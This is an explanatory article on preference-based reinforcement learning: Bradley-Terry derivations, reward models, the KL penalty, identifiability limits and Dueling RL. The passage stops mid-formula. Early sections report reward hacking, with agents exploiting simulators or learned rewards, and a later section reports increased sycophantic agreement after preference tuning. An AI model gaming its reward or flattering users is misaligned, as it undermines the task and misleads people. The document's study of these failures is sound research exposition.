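# Preference-based reinforcement learning from one-bit comparisons: the Bradley-Terry model and the limits of a scalar reward

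## Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgments about which of two behaviours is better, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards that a designer has to specify in advance. Researchers first applied the comparison method to small control problems, then to simulated robots and video games, and since about 2019 to language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses RLHF as the broader term, which also includes ratings, corrections and written comments, and keeps "preference-based" for comparisons and rankings. Standard RLHF still uses comparisons. Developers fit a model of the reward to them, then train the agent to score well on that model.

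### Agents, rewards and returns

Take a robot that has to clean a table. At each moment the robot, the *agent*, is in some *state*, which here means whatever its cameras and joint sensors register. It takes an *action*, say moving its arm ten centimetres to the left, and ends up in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that picks the actions, nowadays usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. One full run, from the first state to the last, is a *trajectory*, and a stretch of it is a *segment*. In ordinary reinforcement learning each step also yields a *reward*, a number R(s, a) that depends on the state and the action. The *return* of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards,

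R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and, if it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Someone has to write the reward function R, which is hard even for the task of clearing a table, because no sensor measures "clean". If the designer rewards the robot for every object that leaves the table, it can earn the full reward by sweeping the cups onto the floor. A single reward at the end, for a table that really is clean, closes that loophole, but then the robot may make thousands of attempts without receiving a reward to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for signs of progress, but the robot can collect these without doing the job, which is known as *reward hacking*. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases from real experiments in which agents piled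 up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, quit a game early to avoid losing points, or exploited flaws in the simulator.

One way round the problem is for a person to demonstrate the task, so that the robot can copy the behaviour or infer a reward from it. This works only where somebody can give a good demonstration, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that people cannot easily demonstrate behaviour on a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. They can still recognise good behaviour, which is all they need to compare two attempts.

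### The comparison protocol

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) presents the simplest version of the set-up, with feedback described in its abstract as "1 bit (0/1) preferences" over pairs of trajectories.

1. The learner proposes two policies.
2. Each policy runs in the environment, which gives two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂.
3. A labeller looks at both and picks one.
4. The learner receives a 1 if the labeller picked τ₁ and a 0 if the labeller picked τ₂.

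Then the next round starts. The learner never sees a reward.

Labellers are not perfectly consistent, so it is natural to model their choices with probabilities. The *preference function* P(a over b) is the probability that the labeller chooses a when the alternative is b. With no ties, P(a over b) and P(b over a) add up to 1. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) defines it this way for trajectories. For three behaviours, a preference function consists of three probabilities, one per pair, and each can take any value from 0 to 1, regardless of the other two.

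Pacchiano and colleagues then assume that every trajectory τ has a hidden score s(τ), which the learner neither knows nor can ask for, and that P(τ₁ over τ₂) = σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)). Here σ is a *link function*, an increasing curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. With a logistic curve, this is the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice in the field. The hidden score is a strong assumption that is not part of the protocol or of what "preference" means.

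A one-bit comparison gives the learner very little information. Suppose one run ends with a clean table and a broken cup, the other with a dirty table and no breakages, and the labeller picks the first. The learner receives a 1, which doesn't show whether the choice was difficult or easy, or whether the labeller preferred that run for the clean table or the broken cup. Working out which states and actions account for a label is the *credit assignment problem*, which Novoseller and colleagues count among the main reasons why learning from whole trajectories is hard.

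Preference-based methods ask people for comparisons rather than marks out of ten mostly because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran into the same difficulty with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. It is less clear whether comparisons are also better to learn from when human inconsistency is not a factor. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip, taken from the simulator. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that predicting them was hard. On Atari video games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

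Labelling interfaces often collect more than one bit per comparison. Christiano and colleagues let labellers call two clips equally good or decline to compare them, and Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a 2026 course on RLHF, describes five-point and eight-point scales on which labellers mark how much better one response is. He adds that almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the learner usually gets only one bit per pair.

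### From labels to a policy

Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and reward directly. The standard pipeline therefore trains a reward model on a person's comparisons, and the agent learns from the rewards the model predicts.

Developers first collect comparisons, then fit a *reward model*, a network that takes in a behaviour and outputs one number, a scalar reward. A link function converts these scores into a probability for each possible answer to a comparison, and training adjusts the network to match the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's answer, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy with the reward model in place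 of R. Human time doesn't limit this step, because the reward model can score as many new behaviours as the algorithm generates. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

A chat model fits the same scheme, with a trajectory of only one step. The state is the prompt x, the action is the entire response y, and the episode then ends. The return is therefore a single reward, r(x, y), with no discounting. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability π(y|x) of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but the reward model scores only the finished text. One-step problems like this are called *bandits* in the theoretical literature. Credit no longer has to be assigned across many states, but one label still has to cover everything in the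 response, including its facts, tone and length.

For language models the last step has a second ingredient, a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, normally the model as it stood just before reinforcement learning began. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, write the full objective as

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

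The expectation E averages over prompts x from a training set and responses y produced by the policy π. The first term is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π shifts probability onto responses that the reference rarely gives. The positive constant β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. In practice, the algorithm subtracts β times the log-ratio from each response's score, so a response that π gives twice as often as the reference loses about 0.69β, and one that it gives ten times as often loses about 2.3β.

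Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. Their reward model had learned from samples of the original language model, and there is no reason to trust its scores on very different text, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. The penalty also preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi note that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Finally, in the experiments on writing style, the labellers judged only the style, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. I think this last reason matters more than it seems to, because it means that the penalty and the reference policy specified a part of the task that the labellers' answers never covered.

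Christiano and colleagues' agents started from random behaviour, so there was no reference policy worth staying close to. Instead, they kept the reward model accurate by collecting new labels throughout training. When they collected labels only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

### History

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011, one by Akrour and co-authors and one by Cheng and co-authors. The early problems were small. Christiano and colleagues describe follow-up work by Akrour's group in which the continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

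The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks. Labellers compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human labels brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 5,500 labels for each of seven Atari games, the agent learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert with human feedback. In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in under an hour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations and beat an imitation-learning baseline in seven of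 nine games, but also reported agents that hacked the learned reward. A learned reward is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors much as it exploits errors in a reward written by a designer.

Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to language models. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. For summarisation they used 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, possibly because copying made accuracy quick to check. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the full pipeline to GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors. Labellers preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter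 model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer rely on comparisons alone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward for language models: human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. A rubric is a written list of criteria; a second language model judges a response on each of them, and the system combines the judgements into one number. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify, while reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need labels and can be opaque. Lambert's rule of thumb is that developers use preferences when there is no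 right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones.

Commercial developers publish little about their preference data, so open models provide the clearest view. The report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language models, places preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and reinforcement learning. This stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses far less data than supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe except for the final stage, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs.

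Most of those pairs get their labels from a rule instead of a labeller. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of them, the "chosen" response is whatever a 32-billion-parameter model wrote and the "rejected" response is whatever a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote. Even so, the paper finds that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubles after the preference stage and stays elevated through the reinforcement learning that follows.

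Some methods also use comparisons to train the models that write rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric, another applies it to two responses, and both earn reward when the verdict agrees with a 0/1 preference label. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric writer for long research reports, partly by checking whether its rubric scores the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. No other part of the training signal comes directly from human comparisons of reports. A developer who has replaced the reward model with a rubric may therefore still depend on the pairwise labels used to train the rubric writer.

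A learner can infer nothing from a 0 or a 1 without an assumption about how labellers produce it. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, so the first question is what that model implies about labellers. The second is when one number per behaviour is enough, since a preference function need not come from any score. The third is what else a learner could assume when one number is not enough, and what the drawbacks would be.

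## The Bradley-Terry model and what it assumes

The Bradley-Terry model gives every behaviour a positive number u, its *strength*. The chance that a labeller picks a over b is a's share of the two strengths combined:

P(a over b) = u(a) / (u(a) + u(b))

A behaviour three times as strong as the alternative therefore wins three comparisons out of four. Machine learning papers usually write the model in its logistic form. To get there, let r(a) be the logarithm of u(a), so that u(a) = exp(r(a)), and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)):

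P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

This r is the scalar reward. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes a passage in which Bradley and Terry recommended the logarithms for judging differences between items, because the logarithms lie on a linear scale.

If three behaviours a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Then P(a over b) and P(b over c) are both σ(1) = 0.731, and P(a over c) is σ(2) = 0.881. The odds are 2.72 to 1 that a beats b, 2.72 to 1 that b beats c, and 7.39 to 1 that a beats c, which is 2.72 × 2.72. Odds always multiply like this under the model, so any two of the three probabilities determine the third. This is a strong assumption, and it lets a learner predict comparisons that nobody has made.

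### Origins

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the idea of a hidden score behind noisy choices in 1927, with normally distributed noise. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo soon followed with the ratio formula, in a paper cited as either 1928 or 1929. He wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* (2013), Zermelo simply asserted the formula, and the field then saw little work for about 25 years. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work. R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959, so some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Economists know it as the binary logit model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

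Chess players still use a version of it. In the logistic form of the Elo system, a player rated R₁ has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400)) against a player rated R₂. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a different unit: a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. (Elo himself assumed normally distributed performances, so only the logistic version of his system is strictly a special case.)

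### Two derivations

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to arrive at the formula, some of which nearly restate each other. Two are especially useful here because their premises are about the person who chooses.

Luce's *choice axiom* covers choices from sets of any size. Let p_T(a) be the probability that someone picks a when a whole set T is on offer. For any smaller set S taken from T, the axiom requires

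p_S(a) = p_T(a) / (the sum of p_T(k) over all k in S)

In other words, removing some options rescales the remaining probabilities, and the odds between a and b do not depend on which other options are available. If we take p_T(a) as the strength u(a) and let S contain only a and b, the right-hand side becomes u(a) / (u(a) + u(b)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. With the rewards from the example, a person choosing among all three behaviours picks a 66.5% of the time, b 24.5% and c 9.0%. Without c, a's share rises to 66.5 / (66.5 + 24.5), which is again 73.1%.

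The axiom is least plausible when some of the options resemble each other. Labellers might split evenly between a refusal and a full answer to a risky question. If a paraphrase of the full answer is added, and they like it just as much as the original, the axiom keeps the odds between every two options even, so the refusal's share has to drop from a half to a third. More likely, the refusal would keep its half and the two versions of the answer would split the other half. This could happen in data like that of Ziegler and colleagues, who asked labellers for the best of four texts. Choosing between two page-long responses is a complex decision, and Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce, who defended the axiom for simple decisions, thought complex ones would probably depend on how people grouped the options along the way.

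The other derivation uses *random utility*, which was Thurstone's idea. A person's impression of a's value is r(a) + ε_a, where r(a) is a fixed score and ε_a is random noise. Their impression of b's value is r(b) + ε_b, and they pick the option with the higher impression. So P(a over b) is the probability that ε_b − ε_a is smaller than r(a) − r(b), and the link function is the cumulative distribution of ε_b − ε_a.

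That difference has a logistic distribution if the noise terms are independent and each follows a *Gumbel distribution*, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The impression of a then lies below x with probability exp(−u(a) e^(−x)), where u(a) is again exp(r(a)). To find the chance that a wins, take every possible value x of a's impression, multiply its density by the probability that b's impression lies below x, and integrate:

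P(a over b) = ∫ u(a) e^(−x) · exp(−(u(a) + u(b)) e^(−x)) dx = u(a) / (u(a) + u(b))

If the noise is normal instead, the difference between two independent noise terms is also normal, so the link function becomes the cumulative normal curve. The result is Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh about which noise to expect. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it is roughly normal. If the strongest stimulus determines it, it usually follows a Gumbel distribution. It is hard to say whether a labeller judges a response by its average sentence or its most striking one, but the two models usually fit data about equally well. They differ mainly on pairs where one response is strongly favoured. The table compares the two models, with Thurstone's scaled to match Bradley-Terry at a reward gap of 1.

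| Reward gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

At a gap of 5, the weaker option wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 1,000 under Thurstone.

Even a good fit would not confirm that the noise is Gumbel. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) showed that other noise distributions produce the same probabilities for pairs. Luce's axiom implies Gumbel noise only when people choose among three options.

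### What the model assumes about labellers

Neither derivation was about people who label a language model's responses. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions about labellers that the formula requires, which in their view the early RLHF papers had not done. They assume that every response y to a prompt x has a true utility r(x, y), which is a fixed number. A labeller A perceives this utility plus a personal bias, r(x, y) + b(x, y, A), and always picks the response with the higher perceived value. They also assume that the difference between the labeller's biases towards the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, with independent draws from the same distribution for all prompts and responses. Then P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). If the difference is normally distributed instead, the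 result is Thurstone's model.

The bias differences in that last assumption cannot be independent across all pairs of responses. With three responses, the bias difference between y₁ and y₃ is the sum of the differences between y₁ and y₂ and between y₂ and y₃, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues resolve this by giving each response its own independent Gumbel bias, which makes every difference logistic without requiring the differences to be independent of each other.

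A fixed true utility means that each response has one correct score for everybody, and that labellers disagree only because they deviate from it. This is more plausible for the accuracy of a summary than for the quality of a poem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most labellers reward confidence, their biases do not cancel out, and the fitted reward will include a bonus for sounding confident.

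A labeller who always picks the higher perceived value gives the same answer when shown the same pair twice, so all the randomness comes from which labeller gets the pair. Tired or hurried people are less consistent, but this makes little difference here. Sun and colleagues note that randomness in the comparison itself gives the same formula, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from a dataset with one label per pair.

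The logistic difference is a much stronger assumption. It implies that a labeller's bias in one comparison carries no information about the next, but a labeller who likes long responses will keep favouring them. It also implies that the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the gap in utility, whether the responses are haikus or proofs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the Bradley-Terry assumptions and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

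A hypothetical example with nearly identical responses shows what can go wrong. Take a clean, correct answer to a medical question, a copy with one misspelt word, and a copy with the wrong dose but no misspelling. Suppose 99% of labellers prefer the clean answer to the misspelt one, because the typo is the only difference. Suppose also that 80% notice the wrong dose and prefer the clean answer, while the other 20% miss it and pick at random. Labellers then choose the clean answer over the one with the wrong dose 90% of the time.

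These results are odds of 99 to 1 and 9 to 1. Odds multiply under the model, so it predicts that labellers prefer the wrong dose to the typo at 11 to 1, or 92% of the time. In fact, only the 20% who miss the error would do so. The typo lowers the reward by 4.6 and the wrong dose by only 2.2, because the model uses agreement among labellers as a measure of how much better a response is. If labellers also compare the two flawed answers directly, as often as the other pairs, the fitted rewards rank the typo above the wrong dose, but each of the three predicted probabilities is off by about 7 percentage points.

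The underlying problem is that a labeller's biases towards similar responses are not independent. Whatever a labeller likes or dislikes about the clean answer is also in the misspelt copy, so the two biases nearly cancel and even a tiny difference in quality decides the comparison. With normal noise and a correlation of 0.99 between the biases, their difference has a tenth of the spread it would have if they were independent. He and Natenzon (2024) make a related criticism of the logit model in economics, which does not account for how much the products differ, and they generalise Thurstone's model instead.

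### Fitting the model

Suppose a dataset contains N comparisons, and in each of them the labeller preferred a response y_w to a response y_l. For a reward model with parameters φ, the average loss, whose minimum is the *maximum-likelihood* fit, is then

L(φ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression sets the probability of a "yes" to σ(w · z), where z is a list of inputs and w a list of weights to estimate. In Glickman's treatment of chess, z has one entry per player, with a 1 for one opponent, a −1 for the other and zeros for everyone else, and the weights are the players' ratings. If each response instead has a list of features Ψ(x, y) and its reward is w · Ψ(x, y), the input is the difference between the two feature lists. A neural reward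 model replaces this weighted sum with a network and keeps the same loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that turns the final hidden state into a single number. They score both responses with this network and subtract one score from the other.

During training, each label widens the gap between the preferred response's reward and the other's. The gradient with respect to this gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 if the two rewards are equal, 0.12 if the preferred response is already ahead by 2, and 0.88 if it is behind by 2. Because only the current gap matters, a label about a typo has the same weight as a label about a wrong dose at the same gap. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the loss for treating all pairs alike, however much the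 responses differ in quality.

Many labels will contradict the true order even if labellers follow the model perfectly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model differed from the noise-free answer. Sun and colleagues calculate that when responses' true utilities are normally distributed around a common mean, labellers get about 67.5% of pairs right if the standard deviation is 1, and 84% if it is about 3.2. A developer can thus get cleaner labels by using either better labellers or responses that vary more in utility.

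### One comparison per response

Chess players each play many games, and public "arenas" where people compare chatbots also test each model many times. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In preference datasets for reward models, by contrast, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 labels. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. For 100,000 responses, N log N is over a million, ignoring constant factors, but the dataset would have 50,000 labels.

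Fitting a separate score to each response would be useless here. A response that won its only comparison has no finite best-fitting score, since raising its score always makes the label more probable. Also, a developer mainly needs scores for responses that were not in the dataset.

A reward model avoids this problem by estimating one function for all responses instead of a separate score for each. Sun and colleagues compare this to sports analysts who rate a new team by its line-up or funding before it has played. For text, the function's input is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the response. If the network learns from a thousand different pairs that labellers dislike invented citations, it can give a lower reward to a new response that contains one. So the reward model can work with one comparison per response, as long as responses with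 similar embeddings deserve similar rewards.

Sun and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, which is also in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). They consider a network that maps a fixed embedding of d numbers to a reward. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that pairs on which labellers are nearly unanimous are rare, that the network grows with the dataset at a suitable rate, and that training ends close to the best possible fit. Then, as the number of comparisons n increases, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. For most pairs the reward differences do too, so the network recovers the true reward up to an additive constant.

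The theorem assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it cannot be evidence that they do. It also guarantees little for datasets of realistic size. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the dimension of the embedding, and k is larger for smoother rewards. With k = 4, halving the bound takes 4 times as many comparisons for a four-dimensional embedding and 2^501 times as many for a 2,000-dimensional one. Reward models evidently learn from far less data, presumably because the features that matter to labellers vary along far fewer dimensions than the embedding has, but the theorem does not cover that case.

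This theory does not require the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove, under some conditions on how utilities are distributed, that comparing responses to different prompts gives more accurate labels on average, because the gaps in utility are larger. Their proof assumes that people can compare a recipe with a legal summary as easily as they compare two recipes, which seems doubtful. Favoring larger gaps is also in some tension with their convergence result, because the bound on the reward error grows without limit as a preference probability approaches 0 or 1. For that reason, they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

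### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that for choosing the best response, any reward function that puts the responses in the right order is as good as the true one. They call getting the order right *order consistency*. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the same order as rewards of 50, 1 and 0, although they imply very different preference probabilities. Requiring only the right order allows a much weaker assumption about labellers, that they are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap in reward is larger. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this condition, as do many others. Sun and colleagues therefore propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss.

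They also prove that a reward model that matches nearly all the labels will mostly match the true order, but the guarantee is weak unless the labels are almost free of noise. For instance, the reward model is guaranteed to order 70% of pairs correctly only if it matches 99.5% of the labels and the labellers are right at least 97% of the time on essentially every pair. In their example with normally distributed utilities, labellers were right 67.5% of the time.

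The argument about order applies to methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. It does not extend to the usual RLHF objective, which weighs the reward against a KL penalty with coefficient β. Doubling every reward preserves the order but has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore produce different policies, one close to the reference policy and one far from it. The sizes of the reward gaps thus matter in standard RLHF, and those sizes come from the logistic curve.

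## How much one bit tells the learner

Standard RLHF depends on the sizes of reward gaps, but each label records only which response won. A learner can still estimate the sizes from many labels, because under the Bradley-Terry model the share of wins depends on the gap. The number of labels needed varies enormously with the gap, and some properties of the reward can't be learned from any number of labels.

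### Information per comparison

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a label is. If the first option wins with probability p, the entropy of the label, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a comparison's outcome is 1 bit when both options are equally likely to win, and it falls towards 0 as the outcome becomes certain. At a reward gap of 1, the better option wins 73.1% of the time and the entropy is 0.84 bits. At a gap of 5, it wins 99.3% of the time and the entropy is about 0.06 bits.

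A label's entropy is an upper limit on how much the learner can find out from it. Labels chosen by coin flip have one bit of entropy each but provide no information about the responses. The information a label provides is its entropy minus the entropy that would remain if the learner already knew the gap. Suppose the learner thinks the gap is either 5 or −5, with equal probability. It considers both labels equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.06 bit would remain if it knew the gap. One label therefore provides 0.94 bit, almost enough to determine which gap is correct. If the learner is unsure whether the gap is 5 or 6, one label provides only about 0.0007 bit. When the gap is large, a label is therefore good evidence of which response is better but weak evidence of how much better it is.

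The usual measure of how precisely data can pin down a quantity is *Fisher information*. Let g be the reward gap, p = σ(g) the probability that the first option wins, and o the label, which is 1 or 0. The log-likelihood of the label is o log p + (1 − o) log(1 − p). The slope of the logistic curve at g is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to g is

o(1 − p) − (1 − o)p = o − p

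The Fisher information is the variance of this derivative. Since o is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p). After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

| Reward gap | Better option wins | Entropy (bits) | Fisher information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 400 |
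| 1 | 73.1% | 0.84 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.28 | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 0.0066 | 15,000 |

Increasing the reward gap from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same precision by about 30. For large gaps g, p(1 − p) is close to exp(−g), so each additional unit of gap multiplies the number by about 2.7.

### What no number of comparisons reveals

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the differences between their rewards, so the probability of every label stays the same. Because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, a reward of 3 for a recipe and 1 for a legal summary does not show that the recipe is better, unless labellers also compared responses to different prompts. This is harmless in the usual RLHF objective, where the constant changes the expected reward of every policy equally. It does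 matter if a developer treats the reward as an absolute score, for instance by discarding all responses with a reward below 2.

Comparisons also cannot separate the scale of the reward from the labeller's noise. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, give the labeller's consistency its own parameter, here called k:

P(a over b) = σ( k · (r(a) − r(b)) )

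At k = 0 the labeller picks at random, and as k grows without limit, the probability that they pick the option with the higher reward approaches 1. The formula depends only on the product of k and the reward gap, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with k = 2 give the same label probabilities as rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with k = 1. A learner therefore cannot distinguish careful labellers with mild preferences from careless labellers with strong ones using the labels alone. The standard Bradley-Terry model sets k to 1, so rewards are measured relative to the labellers' noise.

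That choice of unit affects training. If a developer switches to labellers who are half as consistent, every fitted reward gap shrinks by half, even if the new labellers value the responses as the old ones did. With the same KL coefficient β, the trained policy then stays closer to the reference policy.

In the model of Agnihotri and colleagues, the labeller may also judge by a noisy estimate of the true reward. More labels from the same person then reveal that estimate more precisely, but they don't show how far it is from the true reward. The paper reports that a learner does substantially better if it knows how competent the labeller is. A developer would have to measure that competence using something other than the labeller's own comparisons, such as questions with known answers.

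The learner can therefore infer strength of preference only from inconsistent choices. If labellers choose a over b 73% of the time and a over c 88% of the time, the learner can infer that b is closer to a than c is. If they always choose a over b, b over c and a over c, the data show the order of the three responses but not which gap is larger, and no finite rewards fit best, as with a response that won its only comparison. People are presumably most consistent about the differences that matter most to them, such as whether a program works at all, so the learner finds out least about how much those differences matter. People may be equally consistent about trivial differences, such as the typo in the medical answer.

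The learner can recover some of the missing information by assuming a form for the reward. Suppose the score of a table-clearing run is a weighted sum of the objects cleared and the cups broken. A perfectly consistent labeller accepts one extra broken cup in return for four more cleared objects, but not in return for two. The penalty for a broken cup must then be between two and four times the value of a cleared object. Further comparisons can narrow this range, and with enough varied runs the learner can work out the ratio of the two weights, though still not their overall scale.

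### Dueling RL

Pacchiano and colleagues build their learner on a hidden score that is a weighted sum of trajectory features. A known function Ψ maps each trajectory τ to d features, and the score is s(τ) = w\* · Ψ(τ), where w\* is a list of d unknown weights. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with this score.

The features can describe a whole trajectory, for example whether the robot ever broke a cup and then hid the pieces. They do not have to be sums over individual steps, so the best policy may need to depend on what happened earlier in the trajectory. The score of a policy, s(π), is the average score of its trajectories.

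In each of T rounds, the learner proposes two policies, π_t¹ and π_t², and receives one bit about a trajectory from each. Its *regret* after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t [ s(π\*) − ½( s(π_t¹) + s(π_t²) ) ]

where π\* is the policy with the highest score. Both proposed policies count, so the learner pays for using a poor policy as a point of comparison. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

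Pacchiano and colleagues also define regret in terms of win probabilities, and show that the two definitions agree up to constant factors when the features and weights are small. They set the probability that one policy beats another to σ(s(π₁) − s(π₂)), which is not the same as how often its trajectories would win. For example, if one policy always scores 1 and another scores 0 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise, the second has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but a labeller comparing single runs would prefer the first policy's run about 66% of the time.

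The algorithm for known dynamics, meaning that the learner knows how the environment responds to each action, repeats five steps.

1. Estimate the weights from all labels so far by maximum likelihood, with a small penalty on large weights. Call the estimate w_t.
2. Form a *confidence set* of all the weights that are still plausible given the data.
3. Discard every policy that some other policy beats by more than the remaining uncertainty.
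4. From the policies that are left, choose the two whose average features differ most in the directions where data is scarcest.
5. Run both policies and collect the label.

The confidence set contains every w for which

(w − w_t)ᵀ V_t (w − w_t) ≤ (2κ b_t)²

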